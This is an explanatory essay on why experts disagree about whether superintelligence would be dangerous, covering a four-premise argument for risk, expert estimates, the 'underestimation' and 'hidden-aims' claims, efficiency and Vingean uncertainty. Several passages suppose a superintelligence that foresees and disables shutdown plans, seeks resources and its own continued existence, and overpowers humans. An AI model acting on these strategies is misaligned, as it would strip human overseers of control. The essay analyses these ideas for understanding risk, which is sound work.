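# Why people disagree about whether a superior intelligence would be dangerous

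## The disagreement and two claims about its cause

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The word usually refers to a possible future artificial intelligence (AI). People who have thought hard about superintelligence disagree about whether it would be dangerous. The concerned think it would probably, or quite possibly, cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The sceptics think this very unlikely. Both camps include people who have spent their careers on AI, so ignorance of the subject does not obviously explain the disagreement.

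Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, stated a well-known version of the puzzle in a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015, when a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the session the same day, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quotes the question. Gates answered that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern a few decades later, and he did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

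One of those people was Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory and had just accepted a prize for advances in AI. BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* set the remark beside Horvitz's view on losing control of intelligent machines: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) was also sceptical, but treated Gates's fear, rather than his opponents' calm, as what needed explaining.

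### Intuitions, arguments and forecasts

An intuition is a judgement that seems true to a person before they consider any argument for it. Many people have an intuition that superintelligence is dangerous, or that it is a fantasy. An argument has premises that a critic can examine one at a time. A numerical forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, ideally with a date. Later events can count for or against it, although no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

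People easily slide from one to another. Someone who finds the danger obvious may accept a weak premise because the conclusion already seemed right, and then report the feeling as "30 per cent". The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris made intuition central to his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He began with "a failure of intuition", by which he meant a failure to detect a certain kind of danger. A Motherboard article on the talk added that people dismiss many likely threats while obsessing over improbable ones, so intuition could exaggerate a danger as well as miss it. Nobody has experience of superintelligences that could have trained their intuition in either direction.

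Intuitions on this subject can also reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known people worried about superior intelligence. But in *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), an episode of Harris's podcast Making Sense, he recalled assuming when young that anything very smart would automatically be nice, because humanity had grown smarter, more powerful and nicer at the same time. He first doubted this in 2001, and by 2003 he thought the problem was serious.

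### The argument in four premises

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case for concern in three steps before listing the holes she saw in it. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed. The outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. And a set of such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans. With the opening "if" written out as a premise of its own, and the wording loosened a little, the argument runs:

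1. People can build a superintelligence, and at some point will.
2. It would have aims, in the sense that it would act to bring about some outcomes rather than others.
3. Those aims could conflict with ours.
4. In a conflict, it would have the power to prevail.

With "could" in premise 3, the argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible, which a sceptic can accept without being alarmed. Grace's version has "probably" instead, and that stronger claim would justify real alarm.

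Doubts about premise 1 take several forms. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, called superhuman AI a myth in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, was more tentative. He suggested in a 2015 comment, quoted at length in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. Computers would then end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. Bengio has since joined those who are concerned. Others thought superintelligence possible but remote. The AI researcher Andrew Ng likened worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, disputes. Progress in AI has since made it harder to argue that superintelligence is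 remote. The *FAQ* originally conceded that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, but by the time of the 2025 podcast, AI systems were earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Grace's own doubts begin at premise 2. An AI system might do impressive work without the dangerous kind of aims. She imagines one made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes that reliably tidies a house. It doesn't look for new ways to tidy the house or resist a change of plan. More capable systems might make strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable, but those plans would never include manipulating everybody's brains, because the systems' makers didn't give them that pattern of behaviour. Buyers might even prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

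A sceptic who accepts that an AI would have aims may still expect them to be tolerable. The physicist David Deutsch took this view on Harris's podcast. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Harris says that Deutsch thinks of future AIs as our descendants, whose values may differ from ours, as teenagers' values do, but will develop from ours. Grace raises a similar doubt on more technical grounds. AI systems learn what human faces look like from examples, and they seldom leave off the nose. If they learn human values as well as that, the remaining error may be small enough to live with, though nobody knows how small it has to be. Horvitz's confidence in careful deployment fits here too, since he could hold it and still think that a carelessly built system could be hostile.

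The remaining disagreement is about power. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson told Harris that if an AI started making too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. The economist Robin Hanson has a more considered reason, which Brundage also reports. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many separate mental modules. On this view there is no single place to improve it, and he sees no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. If he is right, a superintelligence would face rivals of similar ability.

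Someone can even accept all four premises without alarm. Yudkowsky recalls first using the example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips in reply to somebody who asked, in effect, what right humans had to constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever those things created would be worthwhile. That person disputed an unstated fifth premise, that it would be bad for humans to lose.

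Some arithmetic shows how much room the argument leaves. Read premise 3 as "would conflict", and let each probability assume that the premises before it are true. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then the product

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

If each of the four premises is given a probability of 90 per cent, the result is about 66 per cent, and if each is given 50 per cent, it is about 6 per cent. Somebody who gives three premises 95 per cent and the remaining one 1 per cent ends up below 1 per cent. So a sceptic needs only one firm objection, and two people can reach very different estimates without either finding any premise absurd.

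### How far apart the experts are

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has put it below 0.01 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put it at 99.9 per cent over the next hundred years in a 2024 estimate. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades.

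These figures are answers to different questions about different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. They also show that people described as "concerned" hold a wide range of opinions. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects humanity to survive, and their estimate is much closer in percentage points to LeCun's than to Yampolskiy's.

Some equally definite statements don't include a number. In a June 2026 conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it. He attributes many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. This is an explanation by error, meaning one that attributes one side's view in a disagreement to a particular mistake. People who are concerned about AI also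 offer an explanation by error.

### The underestimation claim

The underestimation claim is that sceptics are unworried because they fail to take seriously what superior intelligence can do.

Harris makes this charge in nearly those terms. In the 2018 conversation he describes a continuum of intelligence extending far beyond the most brilliant humans, and says that most people never think about it and so "have a default doubt that it exists". Yudkowsky applies the charge to Tyson, whom he accuses of "failing to respect the AI's intelligence". Tyson pictures himself holding the gun, but never asks what he would do if he were the one in the box. If he were there and smarter than the person outside, he presumably would not begin by making demands.

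Yudkowsky is more careful about AI researchers. Harris suggests that many of them secretly believe only a biological brain can produce general intelligence, but Yudkowsky replies that they would reject that description. He thinks instead that "they're not imagining enough changing simultaneously". A researcher who has spent a month getting a program to draw the digits from zero to nine knows how much work each new ability takes, and naturally asks who would bother to teach a machine to deceive. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that works out for itself how people behave, as humans do, and so doesn't need to be taught deception. Some people say that they themselves have trouble imagining superintelligence. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a forum post about why the public cares so little, blames a "feeble mind" that cannot grasp the idea, and includes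 the writer's own mind in that description.

The claim is that sceptics expect less of superior intelligence than worried people do, that they are wrong to expect less, and that this is why they are not worried. Each of these three parts could be false on its own. If the third is true, a sceptic who came to expect more would start to worry. Evidence for the claim would include sceptics who imagine a superintelligence less cunning than an ordinary clever human, or sceptics who change their minds after thinking concretely about greater abilities.

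Sceptics who expect as much of superintelligence as concerned people do, and who rest their case on premise 2 or 3, would count against the underestimation claim. Yudkowsky himself describes people who respect intelligence greatly and take its power for granted, and for that reason cannot see why something so smart would keep making paperclips. He distinguishes them from people who can easily picture a machine mindlessly making paperclips but find it hard to believe that it could become powerful. The underestimation claim fits this second group far better.

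The people who are concerned might also be the ones in error. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a blog post on Harris's talk, objects that he treats intelligence as "an unproblematic universal yardstick". If that objection is right, they may be crediting a single quality with more than it can deliver. Motive might also explain some of the disagreement. Nate Soares, who came to run MIRI and wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, told Harris he was surprised by how easily policymakers often accepted the argument, while people in Silicon Valley, whose salaries depended on not believing it, pushed back. If he is right about the cause, money explains at least some of the resistance he met in Silicon Valley, though his evidence is his own memory of meetings.

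### The hidden-aims claim

The hidden-aims claim is that a large gap in intelligence leaves the less intelligent party without insight into the other's aims.

People usually support this claim with a comparison to animals. Harris says that if chimpanzees wondered what it would be like to be five times smarter than the smartest chimp, they would never imagine the things humans do. According to the Future of Life Institute, he asks in his TED talk how people could "even understand, much less constrain" a mind that did thousands of years' worth of human intellectual work every week. The *FAQ* makes the same point with lions, which cannot comprehend the game humans are playing with them.

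Most of these statements are about what the stronger party does and how, while the claim is about what it wants. People can understand an aim without understanding the method used to achieve it. Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the Middle Ages the design of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they do not know, but they could understand why someone would want a cool room. He warns that "the unknowable is a concept you have to be very careful with", and his own position is narrower than the hidden-aims claim. He holds that people can reason about a powerful AI as if it were trying to do something, without necessarily knowing what.

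The claim would gain support if observers' guesses about an agent's aims got worse as the agent's lead in intelligence grew, with everything else about the agent held fixed. Cases in which a much weaker party reliably reads a stronger one's aims would count against it, as would evidence that something other than the gap in intelligence hides those aims. Soares points out that developers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, and that nobody knows what the individual numbers mean. This is true of mediocre and brilliant systems alike. Yudkowsky cites the examinations of imperial China, which promoted candidates who wrote convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The essays revealed who knew what the examiners wanted to hear, and candidates did not have to be more intelligent than the examiners to fool them.

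Even if the claim is true, it does not support the concerned side on its own. A person with no insight into a superintelligence's aims has no grounds for trusting them or for expecting them to be hostile. Alarm requires a further reason to think that most of the aims such a mind might have would be bad for humans. Concerned people usually cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued existence.

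## What it means to take intelligence seriously

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people underestimate the power of intelligence. He complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, when it ought to make them think of human beings in general.

The word "intelligence" is used for two different ideas. Psychologists use the letter g for a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so g measures differences among people. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle a wide range of tasks that other species cannot even begin. He likened the variation that g picks up to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Someone who takes "superintelligence" to mean an enormous g score will picture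 a superb professor. Such professors rarely frighten anybody, since they may be poor or awkward, and a man with a gun can order them about. Yudkowsky replies that humans began with no great advantage in claws or teeth, and that they invented the weapons and money that now seem to outrank intelligence. Charm and leadership, which mice lack, are also abilities of the brain.

Yudkowsky warns that people who underestimate intelligence could cause a disaster by building a machine with little care over what it will do, because they don't believe it is powerful enough to hurt them. But he adds that they will also underestimate its benefits, including the help AI might give against other threats to humanity. He then criticizes what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be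 full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would have to want to bake them. Another of his examples of the fallacy is the argument that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity. So a person who accepts that AI could have very large effects still needs a premise about its aims before they have a reason to be afraid.

### Possible sources of the mistake

In *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky suggests that people's reactions to superhuman AI often depend on what they think of in the first half-second after hearing the word "intelligence". Often they think of "booksmarts", such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. To counter this, he imagines an observer millions of years ago looking at early humans, who were soft animals without claws, armour or venom. The observer would have been sure that they could never work metal, since no animal's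 body produces enough heat to melt it. That would have been a mistake, because the observer considered only what the animals had and not what they might work out how to get.

Yudkowsky also suggests a subtler cause. People can imagine roughly how to reach the Moon, cure smallpox or manufacture computers. They find it much harder to imagine one trick that could do all three, although human brains have done all three. A promise to do many unrelated things at once therefore "just sounds wrong". Yudkowsky's examples include travelling to Mars, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

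Yudkowsky and Soares also blame films. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that Hollywood shows cleverness by giving a character a British accent, a knowledge of science facts or no luck in love, and seldom by showing plans that work. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI with orders to promote world peace decides to exterminate all life on Earth. It tries to do this by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it, and it guards the city with robots that the heroes can beat in a fight. Many viewers could think of a quicker method, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, promptly listed better ones when Yudkowsky and Soares asked it in December 2024. Films need plans that heroes can defeat, so such plans are poor evidence of what audiences believe about real machines.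 Sceptics' objections would be better evidence if they worked only against a machine as unintelligent as Ultron, which is roughly how Yudkowsky reads Tyson's plan to unplug the AI or shoot it.

*My Childhood Role Model*, an essay Yudkowsky published in May 2008, is about the scale on which people picture intelligence. In everyday life it runs from the village idiot to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other humans. Yudkowsky draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and the two humans close together. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

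The diagram puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because it shows distance "in the space of brain designs", and their brains have the same parts. But Hofstadter had a point, because a small difference in design can make a large difference to what a mind achieves, and by achievement the two belong far apart. The argument for concern needs the line to continue far beyond Einstein, and the village idiot's position can't establish that, whether or not the two are close. Yudkowsky admits that the minds he used to imagine beyond Einstein came from science fiction, and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. A better argument in the same essay is that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over shares of the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It would be surprising if they were close to the best possible brains for physics.

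A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of the essay, reports that Hofstadter does not look forward to the singularity, the point at which machines overtake people, because he thinks it will be the end of humanity. If that is accurate, a person can share Hofstadter's view that Einstein is far above other people and still be alarmed by the prospect of smarter machines.

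### Efficiency

Yudkowsky and Soares have a fairly exact idea of what it would mean to respect a mind's intelligence, and it starts from what intelligence does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, divides this work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that bring about some outcome). Neither requires book learning or anything like a human brain.

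Predictions can all be scored by the same rule, though some rules reward overconfidence. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who honestly says 80 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average, while one who claims to be certain it will happen earns 0.8. If the score is the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest answer does best on average. Skill at steering events toward a goal has no common scoring rule, because two equally skilled agents may want different things, so each has to be judged by its own goals.

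There is a notion of efficiency for each kind of work. A is epistemically efficient relative to B in a domain if B cannot predict any way in which A's estimates are wrong. A is instrumentally efficient relative to B in a domain if B cannot predict any way in which A's choices fall short of A's goals. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an earlier article on a website about AI safety, has slightly more technical definitions, which are easy to put into symbols. If A estimates a quantity x as a, epistemic efficiency means that

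E_B(x − a) = 0,

where E_B is the average that B expects, given everything B knows, including A's estimate. The error may be large, but B has no reason to adjust the estimate up or down. Instrumental efficiency means that, for every strategy s that B can think of,

E_B(U_A(A's choice)) ≥ E_B(U_A(s)),

where U_A measures how well an outcome serves A's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most familiar example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. If he makes a move against you that looks bad, you search the board for what you missed. Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose you notice every real blunder, but one good move in twenty also looks bad to you. If Carlsen blunders once in a thousand moves, only about 2 per cent of his bad-looking moves are real blunders. If a player at your local club blunders once in twenty moves, the figure is about half, so you should take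 your own analysis seriously.

So an opponent is efficient relative to you only if they are so much better that you doubt your own judgment before theirs. Efficiency also depends on the observer, so Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes how an observer becomes unable to see a program's flaws as the program improves. A chess program from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who could notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. By 2015 an ordinary player without a computer could no longer find any such habit, and could explain a move only by saying that it was likely to lead to a win.

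The price of a well-traded share is epistemically efficient relative to most people, although no single mind sets it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. This gives him no advantage, because the people selling to him also know about Super Mario. If nobody in finance did, the first fund to find out would buy shares until the price rose enough that the discovery was no longer worth anything. Traders remove the errors they can see because they make money by doing so. Economists call this the efficient market hypothesis, though Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred "inexploitable prices", which does not suggest that markets are wise or fair. Tomorrow's price may be very different from today's, but the uncle can't tell whether it will be higher or lower. People do occasionally know better than the market. Yudkowsky and Soares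 note that the investor Warren Buffett bought into Bank of America while it was in trouble and had gained twelve billion dollars six years later, but he was outguessing the market about one company among many.

In the remaining example, aliens whose science is thousands of years ahead of ours visit Earth and estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their figure will be wrong, since nobody could count the atoms exactly. But it would be odd for us to predict that the aliens will probably overlook some atoms, because hydrogen is so light, and guess about 10 per cent too low. If we can think of that correction, the aliens can think of it too.

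The alien example is the closest of the three to a superintelligence, but it has the least support from experience. Carlsen has a record of wins, and traders have a financial reason to correct a share price. The alien example rests only on the argument that aliens could think of anything we could, which works only where they also have our information. An alien that had never looked in your pocket might misjudge how many coins were in it, and you would know whether its guess was too high or too low. Arbital similarly requires that an efficient agent be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any human or human institution uses.

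### What the idea rules out

The main use of instrumental efficiency is to reject stories about what a very intelligent machine would do. Suppose somebody predicts that an AI bent on making paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million of them, and you can see another plan that would yield two million. If the AI is efficient relative to you, it will not choose the poorer plan unless you have misjudged one of the two. You can't conclude that it will choose yours, because it may have found something better than either. (This is Vingean uncertainty: being unable to predict a smarter agent's particular actions while still expecting it to reach its goal.)

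Many schemes for outwitting a superintelligence don't take its intelligence seriously. A plan to wait until the machine misbehaves and then switch it off usually assumes that the machine hasn't thought about the switch, even though everyone discussing the plan has. Other people hope to persuade a paperclip-making AI that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. Arbital suggests replacing the AI with a time machine that checks the future and always outputs whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Nobody would try to persuade a time machine, so they would ask instead whether trade really does produce the most paperclips.

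The article warns that the time machine is much more capable than an efficient agent has to be. The time machine could produce the key to a strong encryption system instantly, because it can see which output works. An efficient agent only has to use its options at least as well as we could think to use them, so it still loses if every option loses. Chess players often see checkmate coming and can't prevent it. A plan against an AI may therefore work even if the AI foresees it. Tyson's faith in his gun is reasonable unless the AI could have made sure beforehand that he never got to use it.

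Yudkowsky and Soares end their essay by warning readers not to think they could find a winning move against a superintelligence that would prefer them gone: "The only winning move is not to play." Efficiency alone does not support that conclusion, which also depends on premise 4 of the argument for concern, that such a machine would have the power to win a conflict.

### Whether the word assumes the answer

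A sceptic may suspect a trick with definitions, since nobody can outthink a future machine that is defined as efficient relative to all humans in every domain. An unsigned comment under the Arbital article on efficiency is meant as a proof but shows this circularity. The writer assumes that an AI will not knowingly keep a bias, and that superintelligences are "definitionally better" than humans at predicting the errors left in their own estimates. It follows that the machine could predict any error that a human could, and would already have corrected it. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption about predicting errors contains nearly all of the conclusion.

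The usual definition of superintelligence assumes less. A mind could greatly outperform the best humans at nearly every cognitive task and still have faults that some human could find. The article makes the same point about the chess programs of its day, which played far better than any human but not so well that every apparent mistake had to be a good move. It adds that companies make mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was the wrong choice but had no way to profit by correcting the mistake. The article concludes that companies are not superintelligences. But some companies are very powerful, so a thing need not be efficient to have a great deal of power.

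Another unsigned comment on the article turns this into a general objection. It argues that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none, and that the problem of making AI safe does not change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. A reply defends efficiency as a compact answer to bad predictions, but grants that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". A comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that Yudkowsky often describes the safety problems as hard specifically for machines that are not yet efficient.

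If these commenters are right, people can worry about machines without first showing that the machines will become efficient. But they can no longer dismiss a sceptic who proposes to exploit a machine's visible mistakes by saying that the sceptic is picturing a Hollywood villain, because a machine that still makes such mistakes does not warrant the deference people give to Carlsen.

*The Futility of Intelligence* makes a more basic objection to the word "intelligence". Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start, but "intelligence" can be used to explain anything. The objection is fair when the only evidence of intelligence is the success it is meant to explain. It fails for the chess player Magnus Carlsen, because his past games give grounds for predicting how he will do in the next one. A superintelligence has no such record,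 so the evidence has to come from existing machines or from general reasons to expect their abilities to grow.

Efficiency still holds as a rule of consistency. Anyone who supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine is far smarter than people in every relevant way should not then describe it falling for a trick that people can see through. Someone who breaks this rule is failing to take intelligence seriously, unlike someone who rejects the supposition.

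### Doubting it and never having pictured it

People who accuse others of underestimating intelligence conflate at least three states of mind. One is doubt that superintelligent machines will exist. Kelly, who called superhuman AI a myth, can still grant that such a machine would be formidable. He disputes premise 1, and evidence about technical progress bears directly on it. Another is doubt that such machines could do much. Hanson expects that no single project will get far ahead of its rivals, which is a reason for this kind of doubt and bears on premise 4. A person can reach either position after years of thought, and it is an underestimation only if it is false.

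Never having pictured what a superintelligence could do is different from holding a position about it. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky thinks that if he had written about a superintelligence in a box, looking at the world through a webcam, people would have asked how it knew how to interpret a two-dimensional picture, rather than what they themselves could work out from a grid of changing dots. They would have been imagining "a ghost in a box" that knew only what somebody had told it. To avoid this, he wrote instead about a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins, thinking for decades. People can correct this failure by imagining themselves in the machine's place, with plenty of time, and treating their best idea as the least it could manage. Someone who has done this and is still unworried can't be accused of failing to take intelligence seriously in this sense.

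Since 2007, machines have come to exceed experts in some fields, which gives a new reply to people who doubt that such machines will exist. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Yudkowsky's list of promises that sound wrong. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had verified it. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

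No one can follow the Riemann proof by reading it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians accept the result anyway because they trust the checking programs, which would reject a bad step whoever had written it, whereas a chess player who accepts an odd move by Carlsen is trusting Carlsen. Few fields besides mathematics have such a check. If an AI recommended a strange-looking business strategy, the owners would have to decide for themselves whether it had blundered or seen something they had missed.

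Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof is strong evidence against the view that machines would never surpass experts at demanding intellectual work, but much weaker evidence about power. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that people who hear "superintelligence" wrongly imagine things like chess and abstract mathematics. He wanted them to imagine a machine that was also superhumanly persuasive and inhumanly clever at long-term strategy. A sceptic who pictures a superintelligence as an unmatched mathematician with no influence over anything could read the news of November 2026 without changing that picture.

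## Whether a gap in intelligence hides the other party's aims

In The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, a 2023 podcast interview, Sam Harris says that people who feel safe because humans will have built the machines are "not taking intelligence seriously". In his view, a mismatch in intelligence is "a fundamental lack of insight into what the smarter party is doing", why it is doing it, and what it will do next.

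Harris lists several kinds of ignorance, and a person can have one without the others. You might not know what somebody will do next, what result they will bring about, or what they want. Suppose you see a stranger at your neighbour's front door with a set of lock picks. Unless you know about locks, you can't say which pick he will use next, but you can be fairly sure the door will soon be open. You still don't know whether he is a burglar or a locksmith your neighbour called. The hidden-aims claim is about what the stronger party wants, whereas the best-known arguments in this area are about what it will do next.

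### Knowing the result but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than ours. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that nobody could write such a story. An author can't write down the plans of a character cleverer than the author. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an idea named after Vinge, opens with this anecdote.

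The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could predict Deep Blue's every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than their program, so they can't have known its moves in advance. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect that it usually would. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

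An imaginary program called RandomBlue shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you know so little about chess that you give each one a 5 per cent probability. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If you knew enough to think some moves unlikely, you would also react differently to a surprising move from each program. An odd move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something you missed, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a bad move. Arbital concludes that people are not "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than their own.

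In chess we know the machine's aim, because the rules define winning and the programmers built the machine to win. With an unfamiliar agent, observers would have to work out the aim. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what the agent's past actions brought about, and guessing that the agent was aiming at that. Someone who had never heard of chess, watching Deep Blue play a hundred games against ordinary players, would soon notice that the games end with the other side's king trapped. They would learn less from a hundred games between beginners, because beginners often fail to achieve their aims. In this case the more skilled player's aim is easier to infer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hidden-aims claim were true.

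This way of reading aims has limits, since an observer may know an agent's intermediate aims better than its final one. Arbital also gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that somebody had designed it well and that the cables carried power, but still have no idea what the power was for.

A related idea is that an agent can be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that people can't think in advance of all the strategies it might use. In the strong form that Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. The air conditioner that would puzzle medieval people is an example. An agent doesn't have to be smarter than people to be uncontainable, because a program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching possibilities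 that they handle badly. Being smarter isn't always enough, either. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with somebody who knows the basic strategy, unless, the article adds, it finds a way to act outside the game, such as offering a bystander money to punch its opponent. All these examples are about an agent's strategies rather than its aims.

### What Yampolskiy proved

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the point about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions.

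The weak step in Yampolskiy's argument is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Somebody with a copy of a chess program can often predict its moves by running the copy, without learning anything about chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together play as well as the program. That is true, but it makes his result a limit on what people can predict unaided. The result also rules out only predicting every decision, not predicting some of them. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, and Yampolskiy grants that people may do better than chance.

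The paper's most important point for the hidden-aims claim is that its result holds "even if we know terminal goals of the system", meaning the goals that the system pursues for their own sake. The proof doesn't show that these goals are unknowable, and it couldn't be adapted to do so. A person who could tell what a superintelligence wants wouldn't necessarily be able to achieve it, so assuming that its goals are knowable leads to no contradiction. Beginners at chess know that Magnus Carlsen wants to checkmate them, but knowing this doesn't make them as good as he is.

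Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that knowing a superintelligence's aims might be the best way to predict what the world would be like once it existed. People will create the first such systems, so they may be able to influence what the systems value. A very powerful agent would reshape the world to suit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly how the world would end up. This prediction requires the designers to know what values they have put in, and Yampolskiy warns that in most real cases they may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better".

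### The argument and some familiar pairs

Written out, the hidden-aims claim looks like the conclusion of a short argument:

1. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than any human.
2. People cannot predict the particular actions of an agent far more intelligent than they are.
3. People who cannot predict an agent's particular actions cannot tell what it wants.
4. So people could not tell what a superintelligence wants.

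Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is plausible when the situation is complicated enough for the stronger party to find something the weaker one has missed. Premise 3 is false as it stands. The gap in skill between a novice and a modern chess engine is about as large as any ever measured, yet the novice knows exactly what the engine is trying to do. To keep the conclusion, we need another argument for why a gap in intelligence would hide the stronger party's aims.

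A client can't judge whether her lawyer's latest motion is brilliant or pointless, but she can usually assume that he wants to win, because losing would hurt his reputation. If he bills by the hour, though, he may also want the case to last, and she can't tell from the motion which aim it serves. The conflict of interest makes her doubt him, and she can't settle that doubt because she doesn't know the law.

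Children have better evidence about their parents. A four-year-old on the way to a vaccination doesn't understand why a parent would let a stranger hurt them. But after years of care, the child is usually right to think that the parent means well, even without knowing the aim of this particular act. This trust isn't very strong evidence of good intentions by itself, since small children also trust parents who neglect them.

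In his own example, Harris asks us to imagine that dogs invented humans to make their lives better, an arrangement that has worked out well for most dogs for about 10,000 years. A dog knows that the leash means a walk but has no idea what its owner is doing on the phone. Harris then supposes that a virus starts jumping from dogs to humans and kills 90 per cent of the people who catch it. He thinks people would kill all the dogs, and that the dogs "would never know why".

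The example shows that a weaker party can be in danger without any warning, but it illustrates hidden aims less well. The dogs in the story correctly believe that their owners love them. They don't know about the virus, or that their owners would put their children first. Dogs protect their own young too, so the motive for the killing isn't foreign to them. A superintelligence might likewise do something terrible for reasons that people had no way of knowing, even though they had understood its attitude to them quite well.

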